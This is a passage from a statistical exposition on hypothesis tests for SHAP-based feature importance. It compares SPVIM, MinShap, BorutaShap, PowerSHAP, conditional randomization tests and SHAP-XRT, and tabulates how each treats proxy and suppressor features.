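| $x_{14}$ | Proxy for $x_5$, correlation 0.05 | About 0 |

Across 1,000 datasets of each size, the test rejected the null hypothesis for the three signal features nearly every time. Its false positive rate was at the nominal level for $x_6$, the only pure noise feature with a reported rate. The test had little power for the proxies, especially in small samples. The 95% intervals covered the true importance too rarely in small samples, but their coverage approached 95% as the sample grew.

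These results are encouraging for pure noise, but an analyst who wants to exclude proxies can't rely on the test's low power for them in large samples. Since $x_{11}$ has a positive true importance, the test will select it almost every time once the sample is large enough. Testing each of the 193 pure noise features at the 5% level would also select about ten of them on average, so an analyst would need to correct for multiple testing. The simulation was also a favourable setting, because the true function is additive and the boosted trees had only one split each, which restricts them to additive functions.

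Williamson and Feng also computed mean absolute SHAP from the fitted trees. Its ranking matched the true SPVIM ranking less closely than their own estimates did. This comparison favours SPVIM because it uses the true SPVIM as the correct answer. Their analysis of 4,000 intensive-care records is more informative. They ranked 37 features with boosted trees and again with neural networks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP. SPVIM depends less on the choice of model because it measures what the features can predict rather than how one fitted model uses them. The confidence intervals were still wide.

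### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* replaces the average over feature orders with the minimum, so a proxy no longer gets credit for the orders in which it comes before the signal feature. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the feature given all the others, which is true for a proxy.

In the paper's example, $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and $X_3$ affects $Y$, with random noise of variance 1 added at each step. Only $X_3$ is a signal feature. The table shows how much adding each feature reduces the variance of the prediction error, for each order in which the features can be added.

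| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value is positive for all three features, but the minimum is positive only for $X_3$.

For this to work in general, a feature that adds nothing to some subset of the others must also add nothing when all the others are known. *MinShap* derives this by assuming that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features and that no dependence disappears through an exact cancellation. Under these assumptions, a direct cause of the outcome improves the prediction no matter which other features are known.

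The two-coin example violates the second assumption. Each coin adds nothing by itself, so its minimum is zero. A suppressor's minimum is zero for the same reason. In the earlier suppressor example, $x_1$ is the outcome plus a disturbance, so the outcome does affect a feature. MinShap therefore protects against proxies but can miss signal features that matter only in combination with others.

The method tries only a random selection of orders, so a noise feature may get a positive score in all of them. In the worst case, a proxy carries information about every signal feature and becomes redundant only after all of them. With eight signal features, a random order has a one-in-nine chance of placing the proxy after all of them. The chance that at least one order does so is 61% with eight orders and 99.7% with fifty. The theorem therefore guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% only when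 enough orders are tried. To pass at the 5% level, a feature's smallest gain must exceed 2.45 times the smallest estimated standard error. More orders also make it harder for a signal feature to pass, because its gain must be large enough in every one.

The paper also describes a version called Max-p, which computes a p-value for each order and uses the largest. Max-p relies on a normal approximation for each gain, which fails when the true gain is zero. The evidence for its error rate in finite samples therefore comes more from the simulations than the theorem suggests.

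Those simulations have 20 features, 3,000 rows and four types of outcome. With boosted trees and 50 orders, MinShap and Max-p controlled false positives and were more accurate overall than three alternatives. Of these, LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures how much accuracy drops without a feature, selected too many noise features. A method based on the covariance of residuals missed too many signal features, and the lasso worked well only for the mainly linear outcome.

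MinShap's selections were also more repeatable than LOCO's. On average, any two runs shared 78% to 98% of their selected features, compared with 67% to 74% for LOCO. Combining LOCO's results over many subsamples removed most of its disadvantage but took much longer. Most of the interacting features in these designs are correlated or have separate effects, so the simulations hardly test the coin problem.

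### Comparison with random columns

A more common approach is to add known noise columns and keep the features that score higher. BorutaShap, a program Eoghan Keany released in 2020, does this with SHAP values. It adds a shuffled copy of every feature, fits a model, and records which real features outscore every shuffled copy. It repeats this with new shuffles and uses a binomial test to confirm the features that do so significantly more than half the time. PowerSHAP, by Jarne Verhaeghe and colleagues, adds a single column of random numbers. It retrains the model many times, tests whether each feature reliably outscores the random column, and estimates how many repetitions the test needs.

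Random columns are a realistic benchmark because they go through the same fitting process as the real features. A shuffled copy also has the same number of distinct values as the original, so comparing the two can reveal features that score highly only because they give a tree many places to split. Passenger ID in the Titanic example would probably fail this test, since shuffling it hardly changed the spread of its SHAP values.

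However, the repetitions don't provide new data, so the binomial test accounts for the randomness of the shuffles but not for chance patterns in the data. Suppose a linear model has 100 uncorrelated noise features. Their coefficients depend on the rows, which stay the same, while each shuffle produces 100 new random coefficients. With enough repetitions, BorutaShap's rule would confirm any noise feature whose coefficient is larger than the median of the largest shuffled coefficient. The largest of the 100 real noise coefficients exceeds that median in half of all datasets. So even with unlimited repetitions, the procedure would select at least one noise feature about half the time, or slightly less often if it also shuffles some signal features.

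A simpler comparison is to add 19 shuffled copies of one feature and fit the model once. If the feature is pure noise and the learning algorithm treats the columns alike, the feature has at most a 5% chance of scoring higher than all its copies. This guarantee doesn't cover proxies, which can easily score higher than their shuffled copies because shuffling breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as with the outcome.

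### Conditional copies and SHAP-XRT

To test a proxy properly, the copies must keep the feature's relationship with the other features. The conditional randomization test does this by drawing each copy from the feature's distribution given all the others. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, explain that the test is valid for any statistic, as long as that distribution is known. An analyst could therefore use mean absolute SHAP: fit a model with the real column, refit it with each copy in the column's place, and see where the real score ranks. With $K$ copies, the p-value is

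$$\frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{K+1}.$$

This tests the same null hypothesis as MinShap but makes no causal assumptions. It also avoids the problem at zero, because it compares the score with other scores from the same process rather than with a normal distribution. The main difficulties are that analysts rarely know the conditional distribution and that a 5% test needs at least 19 copies of each feature, or 3,800 refits for 200 features.

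Teneggi and colleagues adapt this test to a single prediction of a fixed model. For a case $x$, a feature $j$ and a subset $S$, their null hypothesis is that learning $x_j$ doesn't change the distribution of the model's output when the features in $S$ are already known. They draw the remaining features from their conditional distribution, once with $x_j$ known and $K$ times without it, and compare the model's outputs. The test doesn't use the true outcomes, so rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the feature carries information about the model's prediction, not that it is signal. As with conditional SHAP, the null hypothesis can be false for a feature that the model ignores if that feature is a proxy for one the model uses.

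The average difference between the two outputs is the corresponding term of the conditional SHAP formula, $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most

$$1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With many draws, a term of 0.96 guarantees an expected p-value of at most about 0.04, but a term of 0.3 guarantees only that it is at most about 0.7. The paper also combines the tests for all subsets into one test, with an expected p-value of at most about $2(1 - \phi_j)$. This bound falls to 0.05 only when the SHAP value reaches 0.975. For a SHAP value of 0.3 the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because a p-value cannot exceed 1.

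One therefore can't use the bounds to decide that a small SHAP value is effectively zero. Even a term of exactly zero doesn't imply that the null hypothesis is true. For example, if the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability before the feature is known and always 0.5 afterwards, the average stays 0.5 but the distribution changes.

### Which features count as null?

The tests can give different answers for the same feature without any of them making an error, because their null hypotheses differ.

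| Method | Null hypothesis | Proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Marginal SHAP in the regression function is zero everywhere | Null | Not null |
| Morzywołek and colleagues, Shapley version | Conditional SHAP in the treatment effect is zero everywhere | Usually not null | Not null |
| Morzywołek and colleagues, leave-one-out version | The feature doesn't change the predicted treatment effect when all others are known | Null | Not null |
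| Williamson and Feng | The feature adds no predictive power to any subset | Usually not null | Not null |
| *MinShap* | The outcome is independent of the feature given all the others | Null | Not null, but the test can't detect it |
| Conditional randomization test | Same as MinShap | Null | Not null |
| Shuffled copies | The feature is pure noise | Not null | Not null |
| Teneggi and colleagues | Knowing the feature doesn't change the distribution of one model's output for one case | Usually not null | Not null if the model uses it |

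In the two versions of the treatment-effect test, "proxy" and "suppressor" describe the feature's role in the treatment effect. The tests also differ on features that change only the spread of the outcome. Such a feature is null for Whitehouse and colleagues, and for Williamson and Feng if performance means $R^2$, because the average outcome doesn't depend on it. It isn't null for MinShap or the conditional randomization test, because the outcome's distribution depends on it.
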